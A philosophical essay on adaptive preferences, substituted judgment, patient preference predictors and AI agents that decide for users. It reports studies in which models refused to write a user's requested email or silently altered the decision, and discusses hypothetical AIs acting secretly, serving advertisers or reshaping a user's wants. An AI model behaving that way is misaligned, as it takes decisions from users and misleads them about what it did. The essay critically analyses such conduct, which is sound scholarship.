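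In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew suggests dealing with the activist by considering how much room the injustice left people to make up their own minds. In his example, Holt doesn't want children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Caring for the child makes Holt pay close attention to what parenting involves, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the agreement counts fully. It would count for less if Holt had come to want children only because wanting them was the safest way to avoid punishment.

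By this standard, Ana's preference is her own if she took an office job because she had to and then found she enjoyed it, but it is less clearly her own if she stopped wanting a bakery because people in the town mocked girls who wanted one.

### When adapting makes sense

Everyone's options are limited, so if adapting to them were enough to discredit a preference, most preferences would be discredited. Enoch gives the example of a teenager who wants above all to be a great composer, finds that she isn't talented enough, takes up philosophy, and comes to prefer it to music. He thinks there is something irrational about this, because she hasn't learned anything new about how worthwhile the two careers are. She prefers philosophy because it would be painful to go on wanting a career in music, which is a little like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has paid her to. But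 he accepts that the change may be good for her overall, and he doesn't think it makes the preference any less hers. Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that they can be perfectly rational if the person would endorse them after reflecting on them and how she came to have them.

Calling a preference adaptive can also be an excuse for not listening. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, examines the tendency to dismiss what they say. Marsh quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who grants that most people think it is common sense that being disabled is worse, but points out that most people thought the same about being gay in the 1950s. The comparison doesn't prove that common sense is wrong about disability. But someone who uses the flourishing test to dismiss disabled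 people's reports has to assume that disability makes life worse. The reports are some of the best evidence on that question, because disabled people know what their lives are like and many of those who doubt them have no such experience.

Being content is also different from having an adaptive preference. Enoch cites Peter Railton on patients who need a colostomy bag permanently. They are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients who need one only temporarily, but they would still rather not need one.

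In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy, and regards only the first kind as irrational. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has built a happy life around the places he can get into and doesn't want to visit the town library, which has steps. He may be right about his own interests, but the town shouldn't treat his preference as a reason not to build a ramp.

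Other preferences that look adaptive are sensible choices among bad options. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, criticises the common explanation that women in the global South have problems because they can't make decisions or imagine a different future. Some writers explain in this way why teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa leave school. But a girl may leave because her family can't manage without her wages, and understand what she is giving up. If Ana had stayed in her home town and turned down a bakery because nobody there would buy bread from a woman, she would have judged her prospects correctly. Taking away such a person's best option without giving her a better one would only add to the injustice.

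### What an adaptive preference can still do

A person's choice can show what is good for her, give other people permission to do something, or make it wrong for them to interfere. Enoch discusses these roles separately, and an adaptive preference doesn't weaken them all equally.

Ana's preference is weakest as evidence of what is good for her. Even ten happy years in an office would show only that office work suits her, not that it suits her better than a bakery would, because she had no chance to find out in her town. The women in Andhra Pradesh were better placed to judge after the programme than before it, because by then they had lived both ways. According to Nussbaum, they would not have chosen to go back. Their experience is a reply to a sceptic who might say that the programme had merely trained them to want what it offered. Luis's manager could learn more from his reaction to a few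 short walks than from his stated preference for staying in.

Enoch adds that choosing contributes less to a person's life when injustice has shaped what she wants. A defender of the intrinsic view could therefore say that Ana gains something by choosing the insurance job, but less than she would have gained if the town had left her alone.

Costella shows that adaptive preferences can still contain useful information. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government closes every medical school, and he comes to prefer farming. Some rankings measure his freedom by how many of his favourite options are open to him. Before he adapts, the set {doctor, farmer} contains his favourite and {farmer} doesn't, so such a ranking correctly implies that he has lost freedom. After he adapts, his favourite is farming, which is in both sets, so the ranking implies that he has lost no freedom.

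Costella's solution is to ask what each option would add to Bob's ability to express himself. Bob may prefer farming overall and still think doctors do more for the sick. If he could become a doctor and turned it down, choosing farming would show more about what he cares about, so he has lost something even judged by his new preferences. This solution helps less if he has adapted so completely that nothing about medicine appeals to him any more.

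Adaptive preferences also give other people weaker permission to act. Suppose Ana's family used to punish her whenever she wanted anything for herself, and she now offers the adviser her grandmother's clock because the adviser admired it. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong to accept a gift offered for such reasons, though not as wrong as taking it without an offer. This seems right, partly because the adviser can easily decline and Ana keeps her clock. He says something similar about a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives have value. That is harder to accept, because a surgeon who refuses to operate leaves her ill and denies her the treatment she wants.

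The permission is weakest when the people relying on it benefit from the person's narrow options or helped to narrow them. The owner of the brick kiln can't defend unequal wages by saying that Jayamma accepted them. Enoch argues that even someone who has not adapted at all, and who takes the best of several bad options, has agreed to that option over the others but not to having only bad options. Scanlon similarly thought that having had a choice does little to justify the result if the conditions for choosing were bad.

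Enoch reaches what he calls a dangerous conclusion about people's power to forbid interference with choices shaped by injustice. One reason not to interfere is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. He thinks this reason becomes weaker, and may disappear, if injustice gave a woman her commitments. But he insists that this is not in itself a reason to interfere. Interference often fails or does harm, and outsiders can rarely tell an adaptive preference from a sensible bargain. Overruling her would also still violate her sovereignty, her final say over her own life.

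This last point matters most to a defender of the authority view. Suppose Ana is about to accept the insurance job, and the adviser gets the company to withdraw the offer so that she will take the bakery she "really" wants. The adviser may be right that she would have wanted the bakery if she had grown up somewhere else. But on the authority view, Ana has the final say because no other competent adult is entitled to run her life, and the council's injustice didn't give the adviser that right. If it had, the injustice that deprived her of the bakery would also have deprived her of the right to decide what to do instead.

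The authority of choices formed under constraint must have some limit. Nobody would defer to a preference that a hypnotist had planted in Ana the day before, and in the case of X, the judge was right to consider whether threats had overwhelmed her. People who can't consider an alternative, or are still afraid to, may not be choosing voluntarily. But a narrow upbringing rarely affects people that completely, and an adult who can discuss other ways of living and still prefers her own does not lose her authority just because a different childhood would have changed her mind.

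Governments can do a lot about adaptive preferences without overruling anyone. Rosa Terlazzo, whose account influenced Enoch's, looks at how good a person's options were when her preference formed. A council that follows this account can admit that it gave girls too few options without suggesting that anything is wrong with women who prefer offices. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants public institutions to intervene to help women achieve their own deeply held desires to flourish. For patients who have no good alternative to what they say they want, BMJ's *Before we judge the preference* (2026) similarly suggests asking what would have to change for other options to become livable.

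The woman who goes hungry for her family is the hardest case, because her health may fail before her society changes. A clinic could offer her meals that she can't take home, so eating them wouldn't leave her husband and sons with less. She might accept, and then the clinic wouldn't have overruled anyone. If she refuses and understands that she may die, anyone who holds the authority view has to treat her refusal like C's refusal of dialysis, though that refusal doesn't excuse what her society taught her to want.

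## Whether predicting a person's choice can replace asking

Suppose Ana's preferences are entirely her own, and the adviser knows exactly what they are. If the adviser gets her the job she would have picked, she still hasn't chosen it. In medicine, getting what one would have chosen is often separate from choosing it, because some patients can't choose anything.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped one morning. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, and doctors were asking her family whether to keep feeding her artificially. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

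In many countries, whoever decides for a patient like S must use "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a question about what the patient would decide if she could, and a moral claim that others should act on that decision. Better predictions would help answer the question, but they can't show that the moral claim is true.

### Relatives and surveys

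Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that compared the treatments people said they would want in hypothetical situations with the guesses of their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had already discussed treatment with them. Howard and colleagues put surrogates' accuracy at 54 to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

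In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) examined whether a "patient preference predictor" could help choose treatment for patients who can't decide for themselves. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use a patient's characteristics to estimate what she would most likely want.

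*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which doctors might learn that 90 percent of similar patients would want a breathing tube. The family could treat this as evidence and keep the final say, as Rid and Wendler intended, or doctors could follow the prediction instead of consulting the family. But a predictor that recommended the tube for all these patients would be right about 90 percent of them and wrong about every patient who would refuse it. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish between patients who want different things.

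Starke and colleagues built the first working version with machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6 percent of the time, which was better than the people's own partners but only slightly better than the 68 percent in the 2006 review. The models predicted only this one decision.

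### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, the P4, partly because critics thought predicting from group statistics fails to respect the individual. They would further train a large language model on one patient's emails, medical records, interviews and other material. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what the patient would want.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that by April 2026 they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Related tests give some idea of what to expect. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers researchers had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments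 and predicted 20 others with about 70 percent accuracy. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype in Singapore that learns people's priorities by taking them through scenarios. The prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time, but the developers don't report how many people took part.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used language models to simulate them. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that about 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's figure is relative to people's own consistency, while surrogate accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly. If people repeated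 80 percent of their own answers, the simulations would have matched only 68 percent of people's answers. The survey questions also weren't about treatment, so even the corrected figure is weak evidence of how a P4 would compare with a husband or a parent.

None of these tests involved patients who had lost the ability to decide, and it is hard to see how one could, because nobody can ask a patient like S whether a prediction is right. Even if she recovered and could answer, her illness might have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability.

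### A match without the patient's reasons

Suppose a predictor correctly predicts that S would refuse artificial feeding, but the prediction is based solely on the fact that most women of her age and religion would. Critics of the original predictor object that S's own values played no part in the prediction.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalising the predictor doesn't solve the problem. If S once wrote to a friend about life support, her family would do better to read the message. They could see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, but training a model on it would lose those details. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will rely on patterns in other people's writing. It might learn, for example, that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The prediction could still be right,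 but it would be a group statistic presented in S's style. The risk is greatest for patients with unusual views, since *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026) notes evidence that language models' answers vary too little from person to person.

Marchegiani would instead use AI to search a patient's writing and show the family what she wrote. Earp and colleagues reply to similar objections that knowing what someone would want is often enough. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why. They add that a P4 could also give reasons, for example by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate.

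A search would find that email too, and the family could be more confident that it was genuine. But a search helps less when a patient wrote a lot about what mattered to her and nothing about treatment. Someone then has to work out what her values imply, and relatives get this wrong about a third of the time. A model might do better, and the family could check its prediction against the passages that seem to support it.

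### A prediction authorises nothing

Consent is a power that takes effect only when a person uses it, so a patient who would have signed a consent form, but was never asked, has not consented. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares relying on what someone would have agreed to with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if conditions had been different.

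The defenders' best reply is that S won't make the decision even if nobody uses a predictor. Her husband, her parents or a doctor will, and they will have to guess too. So a predictor doesn't take a decision away from S, as Ana's adviser did from Ana, who was about to make one. Earp and colleagues claim only that a predictor would help others respect the autonomy S used to have, and they want people to remain responsible for the decision.

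A patient can also give real authorisation in advance. Earp and colleagues would like people to decide, while they still can, whether a predictor may use their data. They also report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would want, for that person to correct and approve. The patient's approval would give the document its authority, even though a P4 drafted it. An agent that keeps acting for her after that needs more safeguards. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent as their proxy for planning their care, and concluded that designers must settle who oversees such agents and when they stop acting.

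### What relatives are for

Relatives may also have a role that doesn't depend on how well they predict. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, and the other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision.

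That is hard to accept if the only reason for asking relatives is to find out what the patient would want. Patients differ in whom they want to decide, and why. In the survey *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, 33.9 percent of people who hadn't named a surrogate, and 21.8 percent of those who had, wanted their doctors to decide. Many who preferred their family said that loved ones knew what treatment they wanted, and a more accurate predictor would serve that purpose better than relatives do. But someone might name her husband because she trusts him, or because he will have to live with the result. If S had done so, doctors who overruled him because a machine was more accurate would be overriding a choice she had actually made.

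### When it matters that someone would agree

Enoch thinks that what an unconscious patient would have agreed to can matter. He compares two such patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds. The other would refuse only because needles terrify him. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient, but he finds it more troubling to treat the first, even if survival would be equally good for both.

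The two refusals differ because the Christian Scientist identifies with her wish to refuse and wants to act on it, while the other patient would gladly be rid of his fear. Giving her the transfusion attacks something central to who she is.

A critic might say that the patient's religious reasons alone explain why the doctor shouldn't give her blood, and that it adds nothing to say she would have refused. Enoch answers that her deep commitments, whatever they are, matter to the doctor because they would lead her to refuse. It would make no difference if she were a Jehovah's Witness instead, since the doctor needn't think that either religion gives anyone a reason to refuse blood.

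Hypothetical agreement can help with non-alienation, or living by one's own commitments. Enoch argues that it can't replace actual agreement where sovereignty, or having the final say, is at stake. Suppose his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but once he insists, the decision is his, and what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. The same is true, with much more at stake, when someone refuses sex. In politics, a dictator who governed according to everyone's deepest commitments would still leave them without the final say.

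Earp and colleagues say a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose differently. They would not withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient because he had a morbid fear of needles. So their predictor would sometimes deliberately recommend a treatment the patient would have refused. That seems right for someone who can't be asked, but if the same patient were awake, competent and refusing the drip, the prediction would be an argument for overriding his refusal. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may treat him in that case. A defender of the authority view would say they may not.

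### A predictor that is never wrong

Suppose Ana's adviser has a machine that always correctly predicts which offer she would choose by Friday. On Monday, the adviser accepts that offer without asking her.

Ana keeps nearly all the instrumental value of choosing, though she loses the practice that Mill valued. The machine copies her mistakes, so she does only as well as if she had decided herself, but she avoids a week of worry.

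How much representative value remains depends on what Ana is choosing. If the machine furnished her flat, the rooms would look exactly as she would have made them, which may be most of what she wanted. Less would remain in a marriage. The machine might correctly predict that she would accept a proposal, but if a registrar married her on the strength of that prediction, she would not have committed herself. The bakery falls between these cases. Signing the lease would have shown that she was willing to risk her savings, while the prediction shows only that she would have been.

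The effect on symbolic value is less obvious. An adviser who follows the machine is trying to do what Ana would do, and so doesn't think that she chooses badly. This avoids the insult found in most cases of paternalism. But if being asked is a mark of equal standing, as in *Value of choice*, a doctor who relied on predictions for elderly patients and asked everyone else would still insult the elderly.

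The machine bypasses Ana's choice, meaning that her decision doesn't determine the result even though the matter is hers to decide. The machine would have picked the other offer if she had been inclined to take it, but this doesn't give her control over the outcome, which depends on a fact about her and not on anything she does. She can't change her mind on Thursday night or refuse. Enoch mentions an example from Japa Pallikkathayil that shows why being certain someone would say yes doesn't give you their permission. A colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

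A more accurate machine also gives the adviser less reason not to ask Ana than it seems to. If the machine is right nine times in ten, asking her would catch the tenth case. If it is always right, asking her would lead to the same result, with only some added time and worry. Either way, only the difficulty of asking could justify not asking. S can't answer, and nobody can ask a sleeping train passenger for permission to wake him at the last stop. But Ana can answer, and if she would rather not think about the choice, she can tell the adviser to use the machine.

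## Whether AI that secures better outcomes without asking wrongs its users

A machine that only predicts Ana's choices will copy her mistakes. An AI that knew enough about her could correct them, and Cass Sunstein, who developed libertarian paternalism with Richard Thaler, thinks this could do a lot of good. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2025) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose and that the law could permit or even require. They would give people information they lack and correct for biases that lead them to harm their future selves, as when someone buys a cheap car without considering what she will later spend on fuel.

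In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects this proposal to the liberal case for letting people choose, which Mill and Hayek based partly on what people know. If an AI knows more than Ana does about her finances, her habits and what she will regret, that argument gives her less reason to decide for herself. Sunstein still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, because they care about different things. A choice engine could recommend the insurance job to Ana and still let her lease the shop.

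Sunstein acknowledges that choice engines might have their own biases or deceive or manipulate their users, and that ignorant or self-interested people might control them. He wants legal safeguards against these risks. But these are all ways a choice engine can fail, and it is less obvious whether Ana loses anything when one succeeds.

### What an opt-out doesn't protect

Brendan McCord thinks the greatest danger is that choice engines would work. His reply to Sunstein, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, starts from Mill's comparison of judgment to a muscle. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years can still refuse the next one, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should. As her judgment gets worse, deferring becomes more reasonable. McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice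 work and 17 percent lower on exams they took without it.

An instrumentalist might not mind. In the earlier calculation, Ana's own decision was worth 79 on average and the adviser's was worth 88. Suppose her AI is as good as the adviser, but years of relying on it reduce her own success rate from 65 percent to 55, which lowers the value of deciding for herself to 73. She still does better with the AI unless she has to make more than 60 percent of her decisions without it. But suppose the AI sometimes secretly serves an advertiser, and in those cases picks the better option only 30 percent of the time. Those decisions are worth 58 to her. If she can't tell them from the others, and they make up more than three in ten, she would have done better never to use the AI. This supports McCord's warning that people who get used to deferring to a good system are easy for a bad one to exploit.

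His other objection would hold even if the AI were always honest and available. On his reading, Sunstein wants to steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. Someone then has to decide which of Ana's wishes come from bias. She may want the bakery because she is overconfident, or because she would accept a high risk of failure to do work she loves, and statistics about bakeries can't show which. If the AI decides, it has partly constructed what Ana "really" wants. McCord thinks people would feel they were becoming more rational while their priorities slowly came to match the system's model of them.

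I think this is the stronger of the two objections, but it doesn't apply to every choice engine. The AI could tell Ana that most new bakeries lose money and ask whether she would still want one. The objection applies when the AI answers that question for her.

### Designs that leave the judging to users

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, thinks people face a dilemma. Without AI, they may have too many complicated decisions to act effectively, but with it they may end up living by "autocomplete for life". He agrees that ordinary nudges are often badly aimed. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who don't need them. Sunstein would solve this by having AI tailor nudges to each person. Koralus objects that it is harder to hold anyone accountable for tailored nudges, because users don't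 know what nudges other people get, whereas everybody can see and argue about the same warning label.

Koralus's alternative is an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes students consider the important questions without trying to win them over to the tutor's own view. The aim is for a person to reach a judgment she would keep if she considered further relevant questions. Koralus gives the example of a hurried diner who usually orders fish and vegetables, and would order the same after careful thought. A banner showing the most popular dish makes the diner worry about missing out, and he orders that dish instead. The banner removes no options, but it leads him to a choice he wouldn't keep if he thought it over.

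An assistant of this kind might ask Ana whether she would still want the bakery if it paid less than the job for five years. But the choice of questions can also steer people, and an assistant that asked only about bankruptcy would lead many people to choose jobs in insurance. Koralus recognises this risk of manipulation and requires the system itself to seek the truth and to draw its questions from communities the user wants to join, though Ana would still have to trust that it did so.

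In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss professionals who use AI in skilled decisions. A radiologist can see when a patient has moved and spoiled a scan, but AI systems rarely give a comparable sign that an output is unreliable, so people trust them too much or too little. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings of likely failure, a clear division of work between person and machine, training that preserves skills, and pauses that prompt users to reflect on their values. They accept the loss of some skills, since a programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if she achieves more with AI. They worry more when people lose control over their decisions and values. This distinction seems right for Ana too, who can safely forget how to compare pension plans but still needs to be able to tell whether she likes her life.

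### What researchers have measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

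Users often asked for this kind of help. Some had the AI write whole series of romantic messages, which they apparently sent unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 5,600 that the user had actually acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message the AI had written and said things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked disempowering them. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. People's approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that an AI has served them well. The rates are rough, because Claude classified the conversations and nobody could follow users after the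 conversations ended.

These rates also leave out much of what matters to a defender of the authority view. By the study's definition, people are disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate or when their value judgments or actions don't fit their values. This is close to what Enoch calls alienation. Suppose an AI secretly accepted the job that best fitted Ana's values. She would count as disempowered while she held a false belief about what had happened, but not simply because she had no say. The low rates therefore don't show that AI rarely takes the final say away from people.

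*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 3,000 simulated requests. In 500 of these, a user asked the model to make an important life decision, gave a reason such as stress, and promised to act on the answer. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2 percent, ranging from 59.5 percent for Anthropic's models to 17.8 percent for xAI's. Typically, a model hesitated and then made a recommendation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. A low score is hard to interpret because the user had asked for a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as targets.

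People seem to mind more when a system acts without waiting for them. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied 305 people's reactions to AI assistants in 23 everyday situations. They broadly accepted mild paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, though they didn't always think it reduced their autonomy. Some may have disliked it for another reason, such as the risk of errors. Or perhaps people can object to losing the final say without knowing what to call that loss.

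### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. An unofficial *Glossary* of its terms defines autonomy as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their own life and purview. Such a right fits the authority view, although the word "informed" allows for soft paternalism. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it said it wants models to apply broad principles with judgment, but keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Respecting autonomy requires such judgment, because someone has to work out which matters are a person's alone.

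OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In a summary of the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Its models follow OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developers who build products with them, and then the user's. In March 2026, OpenAI added that people need to understand how AI treats them and why, so they can question it.

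Models don't always carry out a user's decision. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models help a simulated company founder think through selling shares to the public. After ten rounds, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45, the model didn't provide an email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15 of its trials, while GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of its 15. The earlier conversation probably explains these failures, because in a related test about rehiring an employee, the five models that Yang tried without any earlier conversation wrote every message the user requested.

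### Five things Ana's AI could do

Ana's adviser could instead be an AI agent that can read her email and write to people for her. The agent is right eight times in ten, and this time it correctly judges that the insurance job would be better for her. It could get her into that job in five ways.

| What the AI does | Instrumental view | Scanlon's account | Intrinsic view | Authority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
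| Decides at her request | No loss | Her work reflects her own judgment less, but there is no insult | She gives up one choice by making another | No wrong |
| Acts within a standing instruction | No loss | Little loss if the instruction reflects what she cares about | She made the relevant choice earlier | No wrong within the limits she set |
| Steers her by defaults | No loss | Depends on the stakes and on whether she knows | Little loss, since she has the same options | A wrong if the aim is to get round her judgment |
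| Acts without telling her | No loss, unless secrecy causes harm later | Her work doesn't reflect her judgment, and she is insulted if others would have been asked | She loses the choice | A wrong |
| Changes what she wants | Depends on which of her wants count | Her choice expresses less about her | Little loss, unless her wants must be her own | A wrong if the influence bypasses her reasoning |

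### When Ana asks it to decide

If Ana tells the AI on Monday to compare the offers and accept the better one, she has used her authority rather than lost it. Someone with the final say over her career can let another decide, just as she can let a dentist pull a tooth. It might even be objectionable for the AI to refuse. If it refused only because deciding for herself would be good for her, it would resemble the friend in Shiffrin's example who won't help with the shelves. Refusing because it wasn't reliable enough would be different.

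The users who said "it wasn't me" had asked the AI for the messages they sent, but people can lose something even when they give it up willingly. A love letter, like Scanlon's anniversary present, is valuable partly because of who chose it. Perhaps nobody wronged these users, but they wanted to have expressed themselves, and the AI couldn't give them that.

Delegation can also gradually stop being a choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new direction in life, drifting into it, and being converted to it. Ana might let her AI order groceries, then answer routine emails, then arrange her week. Then an email arrives from her landlord, and the AI answers it. Ana agreed to each of the earlier steps, but she never decided to let the AI deal with her landlord.

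For delegation to be a choice, Ana has to know roughly what decision she is handing over and be able to keep it for herself. A sentence on page 30 of the terms of service doesn't authorise an AI to turn down a lease, and she doesn't really choose to delegate if her employer would dismiss her for not using the agent. She must also be able to take the decision back, which means she can notice that she is unhappy with how things are going and call a halt. This can't require her to decide as well as the AI, since then nobody could delegate to a better judge. Sharma and colleagues describe users who couldn't decide whether to shower or eat first without asking an AI. Some of these users may have lost the ability to take decisions back.

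### When it follows a standing instruction

Suppose Ana told the AI in March to turn down anything that would risk more than half her savings. In October, the landlord offers her the shop for a deposit of 60 percent of her savings, and the AI declines. Ana had already decided about offers like this one, though not about this particular shop. Her instruction may even reflect her values better than a hurried choice in October would have.

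If she had only told the AI to be careful with her money, it would not have had permission to close off a career. The more important and harder to reverse a decision is, the more clearly her instruction has to cover it. The AI should ask if it is in doubt, though asking can affect what people do. Yang had people tell an assistant to prepare a letter cancelling an investment, and 88 percent of them sent the letter when the assistant simply wrote it, compared with 61 percent when it first asked whether they wanted its opinion.

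The case is harder if Ana changes her mind and tells the AI to take the shop. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Someone can sensibly use an instruction to protect herself from her own later wishes, like the tempted diner who books a table at a vegetarian restaurant. If she later asks for something the instruction rules out, the AI should remind her of it. But she can withdraw the instruction by saying so, unless she clearly said that it should hold even against her later requests. And if the AI only infers from her past behaviour that she is cautious, she has given no instruction.

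Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that AI companies give people such control through an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being and not just their immediate approval. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. It would have to justify any disagreement, and they could overrule it. If Ana asked for an assistant that challenges her, she could hardly call its criticism of the bakery paternalistic.

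### When it steers her by defaults

The AI might put the insurance job at the top of its comparison. It has to put something first, so on Sunstein's argument some influence on people's choices is inevitable. Koralus replies that many ways of presenting a choice lead to the same results on average, and that an unplanned order differs from one designed to produce a result. His second point matters more here. Ana has no complaint if the AI lists the job first under some arbitrary scheme. But if it does so because she is likely to pick the first item without thinking, it is using a weakness in her judgment to bypass that judgment, even though the result is good for her.

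Telling her would remove much of the problem. If the AI put the job first and explained that it thinks the job would suit her better, she could treat the ranking as advice and disagree with it.

A default that takes effect if Ana does nothing is more serious. Suppose the AI will accept the job on Friday at noon unless she objects. Like the gym member with the locker, she has a choice. If the default were a magazine subscription and she knew about the deadline, she might have little to complain about. But Scanlon thinks that nobody should end up married because they forgot to answer a letter. A career isn't quite as serious as a marriage, but it is serious enough that Ana's silence shouldn't count as acceptance unless she agreed to that arrangement. An opt-out therefore preserves more of her freedom when she knows about it, can easily use it, and wouldn't lose much by overlooking it.

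### When it doesn't tell her

If the AI writes to the landlord on Wednesday to say that Ana is no longer interested, it does what the adviser did. The authority view gives the clearest grounds for condemning this, and they hold even if the AI predicted her choice perfectly. An instrumentalist has less reason to object. If telling Ana would have upset her, keeping the secret may even make her better off. But the same AI may act for millions of people, who can't report its mistakes if they don't know what it has done. That is a good instrumental reason for a rule against secrecy, even if breaking the rule would help Ana.

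Yang's experiment suggests that people wouldn't always notice. For 60 of its 360 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't point out the change. Forty-five of them sent it. On average, people in this group didn't think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people who got the letter they had requested did. Of those 45, 34 later said they wanted to suspend the investment, but 11 still said they wanted to cancel it, which the letter they sent didn't do. We can't tell from the experiment how many of them had read the letter carefully, and the money was imaginary. Many people also changed their minds when the assistant did exactly what they asked.

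The fact that these people could have read the letter and asked for changes doesn't excuse the AI, because they had asked it to carry out a decision they had already made. An assistant that does something else and leaves the user to find out has taken over the decision while making her responsible for it. Similarly, Ana's AI needs to do more than keep a log of its emails that she could check. It should tell her before it answers the landlord, or immediately afterwards if what it has done can still be undone.

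### When it changes what she wants

The AI could also change what Ana wants instead of interfering with her inbox. For six months, it praises her whenever she is careful and mentions bakeries mainly when one has closed. By Friday, she no longer wants the shop, so she turns it down herself and is pleased with her decision.

On the instrumental view, it is hard even to tell whether this made her better off. Suppose that by her old preferences the bakery was worth 100 and the job 60, and by her new ones the job is worth 100 and the bakery 40. Taking the job leaves her 40 worse off by her old preferences and 60 better off by her new ones. If a person's latest preferences always count, an AI can secure a perfect outcome for anyone by teaching them to want whatever they were going to get. Instrumentalists who want to avoid this have to measure her good by something else, such as her happiness or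 health, or explain why the AI may not choose the preferences they judge it by.

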